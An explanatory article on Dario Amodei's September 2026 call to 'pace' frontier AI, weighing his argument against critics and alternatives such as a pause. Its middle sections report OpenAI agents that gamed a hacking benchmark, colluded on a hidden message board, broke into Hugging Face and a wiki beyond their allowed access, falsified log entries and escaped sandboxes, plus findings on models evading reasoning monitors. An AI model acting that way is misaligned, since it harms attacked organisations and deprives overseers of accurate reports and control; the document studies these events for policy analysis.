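# Dario Amodei's September 2026 call to slow frontier AI and Sam Altman's agreement

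## The events that led to the call

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI systems were gaining abilities faster than anyone was learning to keep them safe, and that the companies building them, including his own, had to slow down. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, publicly agreed within hours, as did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also develops AI.

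Others had proposed slowing or pausing AI as early as 2023. Amodei writes that the idea made little sense to him then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Two developments in the summer of 2026 changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked another company, though nobody had asked them to.

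### Terms and people

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build these models. An AI agent is a model that works on a task by running commands, reading the results and choosing its next step without a person approving each one. A lab can run thousands of agents at once from a single model.

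Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A misaligned system does not reliably do so, even if it shows no sign of malice. For example, an agent told to pass a test may competently pursue a slightly wrong goal by finding a way to cheat.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same faster. Part of this loop is already running. In June 2026, Anthropic published research showing that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the new code in its codebase, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The loop makes misalignment more worrying because people would have less and less time to check each generation before it started building the next. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told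 Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand control to such a process if the system isn't clearly aligned.

Amodei is a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, Altman's company and the maker of ChatGPT. He founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and others, and the company has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety. The two companies compete for customers and researchers, and by September 2026 they were about to compete for shareholders too. Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list on the stock market as early as mid-October at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing an offering at more than $1 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

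Both had nonetheless raised the subject before the summer's events, as a proposal for some later date. Anthropic did so in early June, and about a week later Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when necessary (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*).

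### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, on how well they could attack software. The benchmark, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to exploit that weakness and bring back a piece of data, called the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

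The best outside account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with help from the safety group Redwood Research. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had already spent some hours on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, though some perhaps only briefly. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. METR's explanation is that they expected it to help the group's wider effort to cheat and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

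METR found that the agents had searched Hugging Face, among other places, for information on how the test was scored. Early press reports had said they were after the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and within hours the group had worked out how to produce the flag without solving the tasks. But the agents had wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained improperly, so they tried to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have just submitted the flag.

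OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to the search for solutions as a primary driver, but it also describes agents attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag. Of the tasks agents discussed on the board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. On either account, the agents were aiming for a passing grade, and no evidence suggests they wanted to do damage for its own sake.

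METR's evidence has limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices, with so much material to review that they had to leave much of the reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable. They and OpenAI jointly chose the questions in scope, and OpenAI could redact the result, though METR reports no undisclosed redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how much damage the agents did.

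The only accounts of the damage come from the two companies themselves. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the platform's public models. OpenAI adds that its agents went on to gain full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and that the episode did not affect its customers' data. Amodei grants that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he fears a similar swarm with greater abilities.

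The slowness of the human response is harder to dismiss. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July. The company connected it to the intrusion the next day and went public on 21 July. Its agents had been leaving each other messages this way since May. One team noticed some of this late that month, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July had not learned of its significance. METR also found falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent records it studied. All the falsifications it saw were small trials, but investigators rely heavily on such records.

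OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and delayed its frontier training runs. About a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had done the same, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Amodei describes the incidents outside OpenAI as similar but less severe.

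### The employees' statement

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement from which Amodei later took his phrase. Pacing, unlike a pause, means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

The signers did not ask any company to do either. They asked only that the US government back an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wanted the world to be able to buy time, and thought it lacked the means to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken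 to many signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

The statement briefly explains that each company, and each country, is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Experts whom Nolan consulted said that a lab that slows by itself risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so it wants the same rules to bind everyone at the same time and a neutral party to verify that the others have slowed. The signers differed somewhat on how to achieve this. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

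The signers included Amodei, Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence. The list had 1,134 names on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, counts 533 signers from Anthropic, nearly half the total, along with 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total was 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026) and 1,386 in a copy of the statement's page stored on 19 September. Nearly everyone had signed within the first week, and the resignation and essay that made the subject famous in September can have added at most 62 names.

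Altman was also becoming more open to a slowdown. In late July, he said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against its new abilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

### Coxon's resignation and the week of the essay

On 28 August, meanwhile, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September. Three days after the release, Pachocki wrote in an essay that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* remarks that this reads oddly coming from the head of research at the company shipping fastest.

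On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) and "gambling with our lives". Nolan dates the post to the Monday, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) gives the 8th.

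According to Nolan, he criticized the two companies for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as careful. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he argued that the safety work at both companies, which he did not call fake, could not withstand the pressure around it, and that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such a thing.

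Researchers had left AI labs with public warnings before, but seldom Anthropic. Coxon's warning carried more weight because he had no stake in talking up the company's technology and because people still at Anthropic backed him. He left two months before any of his equity would have vested, and his post had passed 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His figure was a personal estimate about an event with no precedent, and other researchers put it far lower, but it was newsworthy because of his position.

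On Friday 11 September, Joe Benton, another former Anthropic employee, wrote that he had left his safety job "to hold AI companies accountable" (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026). Amodei published his essay the next day. Berkowitz wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) that the essay was not necessarily a direct response to Coxon.

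Altman agreed about two and a half hours after Amodei's announcement. X encodes the posting time in each post's number, and the numbers in Berkowitz's links give 14:01 UTC for Amodei's announcement, 15:01 for Musk's "Dario is right" and 16:30 for Altman's agreement. Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman agreed "a day after" Amodei, but the article appeared on the evening of Saturday 12 September and dates Amodei's essay to the same day. The discrepancy may partly stem from a longer statement that Altman made on Sunday, which Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) covers.

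### Timeline

- **8 July 2026:** OpenAI's agents set up the message board from which they later organise the attack.
- **11–13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses that the agents were its own.
- **28 July:** Employees of frontier labs publish "Pacing the Frontier" with 1,134 signatures.
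- **26 August:** OpenAI and METR publish separate reports on the break-in.
- **28 August:** OpenAI starts training a model more powerful than Astra.
- **3 September:** OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra.
- **6 September:** Pachocki warns against continued scaling at maximum speed.
- **8 September:** Coxon resigns from Anthropic.
- **12 September:** Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier"; Musk and Altman endorse it the same day.
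- **13 September:** Altman sets out his support for pacing at greater length.
- **19 September:** The employees' statement stands at 1,386 signatures.

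## Amodei's argument that capabilities are outrunning safeguards

Amodei's case for slowing down joins the two developments that changed his mind, roughly like this:

1. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors.
2. AI agents can act together against their developers' intentions. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of them attacked a company nobody had asked them to attack.
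3. A swarm with the same degree of misalignment and greater capabilities could do catastrophic damage.
4. Preventing this requires safety work, which takes time, and today's models are finally good enough subjects for that work to pay off.
5. Developers must therefore slow the rate at which they improve capabilities, so that safety work can keep up.

Amodei uses the swarm as evidence that a danger exists and the acceleration as evidence that it is close. If AI had not sped up, the danger would still arrive, but later, and companies might be able to deal with it at their present pace. His argument also assumes that safeguards are falling behind, since he imagines a stronger swarm with "a similar level of *misalignment*". If AI became safer as quickly as it became stronger, there would be much less reason to slow down.

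### The forecast for 2027

Amodei worries that 6–12 months after the essay, a more capable swarm could seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Counting from 12 September 2026, that window runs from March to September 2027. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under a single controller, and a persistent one is hard to remove. He expects the possible damage to keep growing after that if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

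Amodei worries about what an AI swarm could do, but he gives no probability that one will do it. The press shortened his forecast almost at once. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) changes 6–12 months to "within half a year" in its opening sentence.

The only reason Amodei gives for his estimate of 6–12 months is "the accelerating rate of AI capability development". He does not estimate how many machines the July swarm could have seized or list the skills it lacked, so readers can't tell why he chose 6–12 months rather than three months or three years. His estimate is a guess, but it deserves some weight because, as the head of a frontier lab, he sees models that outsiders don't.

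In April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Amodei wrote in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Taking over the internet would require both skills, on a vast range of devices. The July agents had some skill at finding flaws, since according to Franzen they escaped through a previously unknown weakness in the infrastructure that isolated them.

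The forecast also leaves out what defenders will do in the meantime. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI systems would probably be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. If so, defences would also improve over the same 6–12 months, and the outcome would depend on which side gained more.

### Why 2023 was too early

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Amodei always objected to such proposals by asking what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Studying alignment on them, he writes, would have been like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He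 calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

He had made much the same argument about regulation. In the June essay, he recalled that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so an early law might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the most serious risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required only transparency. By June 2026 he thought the evidence justified binding rules modelled on those for aviation, with compulsory third-party testing and the power for government to block unsafe models. He thought harsher measures might become necessary, perhaps relatively soon, if the most powerful systems came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", but he did not want to "get ahead of ourselves". He called for a slowdown three months later, after the Hugging Face incident.

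In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compared AI progress to a bus that people can steer but cannot stop. By November 2026 he was writing that steering was no longer enough and that the industry also had to slow down, although he still considered stopping infeasible and undesirable.

The bacteria comparison works better for laboratory research than for politics. Amodei says that pacing would also give society more time for public deliberation, and in June he complained that policy was at least a year behind the technology. But legislators could have used extra time in 2023 too. Given his view of early regulation, he might reply that deliberating about dangers nobody can yet specify achieves little. That is reasonable, but if slowing down only makes sense once models are capable enough to misbehave in ways worth studying, there is little time to do it before it is too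 late.

### What an extra year or two would buy

Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that companies spend it on alignment. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, he names four areas of work:

- **Operational excellence:** monitoring models, securing the sandboxes (closed environments) in which agents run, and fixing faults in training environments and data.
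- **Alignment:** training models to behave as intended.
- **Interpretability:** the science of working out what happens inside a model, which might eventually serve almost as a brain scan does for a person.
- **Testing and evaluation:** building a wider range of tests, because more capable models get better at appearing aligned while hiding real problems.

Some of this work depends more heavily on current models. A weak model can't hide a flaw from its testers, so researchers can only develop tests for hidden flaws on models strong enough to have them. Researchers also need strong models to study how agents behave in large groups. METR learned how the July agents treated their "peers" from the records of agents that could already collaborate for days, and no such records existed in 2023. Interpretability researchers can start on small models, but they still have to test whether their methods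 work on large ones.

Operational excellence is different because sealing a sandbox properly is mostly ordinary engineering, and OpenAI's teams needed no scientific advance to warn one another about the agents' messages. A company could fix such problems without slowing its research if it gave them priority. The argument for slowing down in this case is that companies in a race tend not to prioritize them.

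The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the whole programme asks too little. In his November essay, Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz (2026) responds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's position holds only if operational excellence and moderate caution are enough, and Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that, economic and social effects aside, safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what the company is trying to build.

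This disagreement matters for the September essay too, because the value of an extra year or two depends on how hard alignment is. Evan Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is a reason both to want more time and to doubt that anyone can say how much would be enough. Amodei answered in November that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

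### Has AI sped up?

Amodei bases his claim about acceleration on accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic have published about themselves, which he cites as evidence that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry. The most concrete fact available is that Claude writes the large majority of Anthropic's code. In the June essay, Amodei wrote that AI models had gone in only four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

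The frontier-lab employees were more guarded in July, writing that it is hard to predict how much automating AI research will speed up progress. Mowshowitz reprints their statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

They had good reason to be careful, because more code does not necessarily mean more progress. A lab also has to decide which experiments to run, find the computing power to run them and interpret the results. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Frontier labs may do better than the average software developer, since they have the best models and know them well, but the finding shows that activity can greatly overstate results.

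There is better evidence that research drives progress. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, ahead of larger training runs. AI that helps with research would speed up work on algorithms. But this does not establish how much of the improvement came from AI, or that the pace changed in the summer.

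The date of the speedup Amodei describes is the hardest part to check from outside. When he wrote, "roughly this summer" covered three or four months, which is very little time to distinguish a lasting change of speed from a run of good results. Epoch AI's finding about Mythos Preview is an independent sign of a jump, but it concerns a single skill and a model from the spring. There is good evidence that AI progress is fast and that AI does a growing share of the work behind it. The stronger claim, that this growing share made progress drastically faster in mid-2026, depends largely on what the labs say they see internally.

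### Was the July swarm a fluke?

Amodei anticipates the objection that the Hugging Face incident was one company's failure. He replies that other labs, including Anthropic, have had milder incidents, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

METR did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, but later reporting suggests it was, at least at OpenAI. Franzen describes how agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had earlier taken over a largely dormant wiki for German programmers. Their internet access was supposed to be effectively read-only, but they found that the wiki accepted changes through a kind of web request they could still make. They left roughly 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 invented identities, trading answers and techniques for getting around their sandboxes. OpenAI acknowledged the episode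 only after it became public. Franzen also cites Reuters as reporting that researchers had identified at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents used in this way, and had linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages on RubyGems, a widely used repository of Ruby software, in May.

Other details make the July incident somewhat less ominous than Amodei's description. OpenAI was running the agents with reduced safeguards to measure the most they could do, so the incident doesn't show that a released model would behave the same way. That is less reassuring about what happens inside the labs, which run such tests and have the strongest models first.

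Amodei also writes that the agents formed a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group. According to Franzen's summary of METR's findings, the sacrifice was that some agents risked their own benchmark performance by running experiments whose results might help the others. Amodei also calls the targets unrelated to the task. They were unrelated to the assignment OpenAI had set, but METR found evidence that the agents hoped to learn how the test was scored.

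A swarm trying to pass a test might seize a great many computers if they were useful for passing, even though running the internet isn't its goal, just as the earlier agents took over a wiki to have somewhere to communicate. This is probably the most plausible route from July's behaviour to the disaster Amodei describes, and it doesn't require agents more hostile than those OpenAI already had.

### Are safeguards falling behind?

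The best outside evidence that safeguards are lagging appeared after the September essay. Frontier models write out much of their reasoning as they work, and developers read it, often with the help of other AI models, to catch bad behaviour. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that this is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models were more likely than older ones to evade a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace monitoring visible reasoning.

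The institute had instructed the models to escape, so the escape tests measured ability and don't show that a model would try it unprompted. The decline of visible reasoning may be the more important finding for Amodei's argument. METR worked out the July agents' goals largely by reading what they had written to themselves and to one another. Investigators would have much less evidence about a swarm that didn't write down its reasoning.

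When a company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model did better on a set of tests. Good tests are hard to build, according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), and researchers have repeatedly found that AI tests are easy to game.

Tests can also come too late. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe risks come from a company's own use of a model before release, and many depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether monitoring covers everywhere it runs. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in this conclusion.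 But the basic point holds, because one of the models involved in the July incident was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a pre-release test would never have reached it.

All of this shows that particular safeguards are weak or getting weaker. It doesn't quite show that safety work as a whole must lose ground, because AI that speeds up research in general can speed up safety research too. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, expects automated alignment research to help a lot, but still argues for restraint because people need enough time at each stage to make sure that the next generation of AI will be safe. On this view, the absolute speed of safety research matters less than whether it finishes before the next generation arrives. AI-driven acceleration shortens both the time available for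 safety research and the time it needs, and it isn't obvious which shrinks faster.

### Institutions and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan dispute a different part of the argument. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They want institutional reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

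This objection challenges Amodei's step from greater capability to catastrophe. If institutions largely determine how AI affects the world, a stronger swarm need not cause proportionately more harm, and we can't predict the date of a disaster from the rate of technical progress. The objection doesn't affect his other premises. AI progress may still be speeding up, the July agents still acted as they did, and safety research still takes time.

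The objection is most persuasive about effects that need people's cooperation. AI can't transform a hospital until the hospital reorganises its work, and hospitals reorganise slowly. A botnet spreads through computers without their owners' consent, so slow adoption offers little protection against the disaster Amodei has in mind. Resilience offers some protection, because a botnet's reach depends on how many machines have known but unfixed flaws and how quickly their operators notice an intruder. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI did.

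Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. This is a reason to doubt that AI will soon take over all AI research, since choosing what to investigate is very open-ended. But it could make Amodei's central worry worse, because verifying that a new model is aligned is much harder than verifying that it scores higher on a coding benchmark. If AI mostly speeds up work that is easy to verify, it will help researchers make models more capable sooner than it helps them make those models safe.

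## What pacing asks of a company, and how it differs from a pause

Amodei wants companies to keep training new models but to take longer over each one. Under pacing, as his September essay describes it, companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", he writes, and he expects that progress "will still seem fast". A pause, by contrast, would halt work on more capable models for a fixed time or until some condition is met.

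Under his definition, a company moves on when its safety work has been checked, rather than on a fixed schedule. A company that finished this work in a week could then move on, while one that ran into trouble might have to wait for months. The length of the wait therefore depends heavily on what counts as adequate time and who decides that.

### The three steps

Amodei proposes three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors, such as METR's, ongoing access like an employee's. The team verifies that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps assess the alignment of models, including the process of training them.
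- **Democratic coordination:** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". They need their governments' support, because some agreements of this kind are legally difficult.
- **Global coordination:** The US and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the problem of verifying compliance.

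A company can admit evaluators without anyone else's agreement, but it can't carry out either form of coordination alone. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators immediately and called on governments to require the same of its rivals. Amodei writes that the steps need not come strictly in order and that some may be much harder than others. When he restated the plan in November, he named China as the country to negotiate with and added that the US should not loosen export controls in the meantime.

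Hosting evaluators, the one step that Anthropic took alone, does not slow anything down. Evaluators make it possible to verify a promise to go slower, which is why Amodei considers them so important, but a company could host them and train its next model just as fast as before. Until a law requires otherwise, Anthropic also decides how long its evaluators stay. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks tolerate supervisors only because the government requires it, and that such monitoring doesn't work without the threat of heavy fines.

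### No rate, no number, no date

In his September plan, Amodei doesn't say how much companies should slow down, how to measure the slowdown, or by when it should happen. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

This leaves a wide range of slowdowns open. Suppose models would reach those levels in one year at the present pace. Companies would gain about 40 extra days by slowing by a tenth, an extra year by halving their speed, and two extra years by cutting it to a third. All three would count as pacing, but they are very different things to ask of a company.

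The day after publishing the essay, Amodei came closer to describing how to set a limit. In a CBS interview, he compared embedded evaluators to food inspectors, and the interviewer asked whether inspectors could keep up with such fast-changing technology. According to 龙 in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, a Chinese report on the interview, Amodei answered that inspectors could tell companies what speed they could keep up with, and that this might become one of the factors that set the maximum speed. He also suggested that companies might agree on how often to release models, provided government took part in the discussion.

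This idea is sensible, but if the limit is whatever the evaluators can keep up with, a company can raise it by paying for more evaluators or giving them better AI tools, even if nobody understands the models any better.

### Four proposals compared

In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, according to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). No leading lab stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium. People started using AI for work and school, and public talk of extinction declined.

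The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for much less, only help building the tools a slowdown would need. Those tools were also missing in 2023, when the pause letter asked competitors to stop together with no established way to verify that they had.

At the other extreme, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence. It would reportedly punish offenders with up to 20 years in prison and companies with a "corporate death penalty".

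| Proposal | What stops | For how long | What triggers it | Who decides | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Nothing further; it was to start immediately | The labs, or governments if the labs did not act | Nobody named, though the pause was to be verifiable |
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not stated | A later decision to use the tools | Not stated; the US government would support building the tools | Not stated; checking would depend on tools yet to be built |
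| Amodei's pacing, September 2026 | Nothing; capabilities grow more slowly | Open-ended, in the hope of gaining a year or two | Safeguards that are not yet adequate | Each company at first, later companies and governments together | Embedded evaluators |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Development of superintelligence | Indefinitely | The bill becoming law | The US Congress | US authorities |

The biggest practical difference is how much judgement each proposal requires. Under the 2023 letter, a lab only had to know whether its next model would be more powerful than GPT-4, whereas pacing requires someone to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to build on. Companies avoid needless waiting, but they can dispute every decision, and they have a strong interest in the outcome. A ban on superintelligence has a similar difficulty with models near the limit, because developers can't be sure in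 advance how capable a model will be.

### Amodei's reasons against a pause

In November, Amodei gave three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build it safely. The first two also appear in the September essay, where he writes that coordinated pacing would not mean losing commercial advantage or the US lead. His reasons are arguments against quite different kinds of pause.

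The worry about authoritarian states is a reason for democracies not to pause alone. If every American lab stopped for a year and Chinese labs did not, the Chinese labs would gain a year. The same worry is a much weaker reason for Anthropic not to pause alone, because other American companies would carry on. In a commentary on Amodei's essay, Stephen Downes quotes Anthropic's separate objection that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing.

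The worry also doesn't count against a pause that China joins, and Amodei apparently accepts this. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposes a unilateral AI pause unless China joins* (2026) reports that he would support a pause if it were verified and included China. The site, which is little known, applies the same condition to slowing down in general. That is hard to reconcile with his plan, in which companies in democracies would start limiting their pace without waiting for China.

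The remaining doubt is whether anyone could get China to agree to a halt and then verify that it had complied. Amodei's own global coordination would face the same problem, and verification would be harder in one respect, because inspectors would have to find out how fast the models are improving as well as whether large training runs are happening. The temptation to cheat would be greater under a complete halt, though, because a country that secretly broke it would gain more than one that broke a mild slowdown.

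Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the rivalry with China is a reason to pause now. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends stopping AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the US could without losing. He believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and the US lead is far shorter than that. If he is right, pacing among democracies can't provide enough time, and they will need an agreement with China in any case.

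The obvious drawback of Lifland's plan is that the US would lose part of its lead while negotiating. Amodei seems to think the US could give up some of that lead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues in the November essay that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. A short pause might be such a precaution, although Amodei doesn't count it as one.

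The loss of benefits is mainly an argument against a global pause, because if Anthropic stopped alone, other companies would still supply most of AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and he feels strongly about delay because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. In the CBS interview, he rejected the Sanders–Casar ban, arguing that the medical breakthroughs would never come under it.

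That is a serious objection to a permanent ban, at least if the cures require superintelligence, but a weak one to a short pause. Whether companies stop or only slow down, the harm depends on how long the cures are delayed. A six-month halt would postpone them by about six months. If pacing gained an extra year or two, it could postpone them by up to that long, so by this measure Amodei is asking for more than the signers of the 2023 letter did. One advantage of pacing is that new models would keep appearing and bring some benefits along the way, though during a halt people could still find new uses for existing models.

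Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely also counts mainly against a permanent ban, and not against a temporary pause, since someone who thinks safety is achievable with enough time has a reason to take that time. He says Anthropic would stop if evidence changed its mind, though he doesn't name that evidence. This is a promise to stop even if rivals or authoritarian states carried on. So his case against a unilateral stop ultimately depends more on his confidence about safety than on China.

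### Too fast, or faster in the end?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks slowing down is not enough. He compares frontier AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. Amodei, he says, proposes slowing to about 50, when "You need to stop the car!" In December, after Anthropic had offered to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he had been too generous and that 85 km/h would have been closer. His speeds are only a figure of speech, but if models were a year from critical levels at their current pace, slowing from 90 to 50 would gain almost ten months, and slowing to 85 would gain about three weeks.

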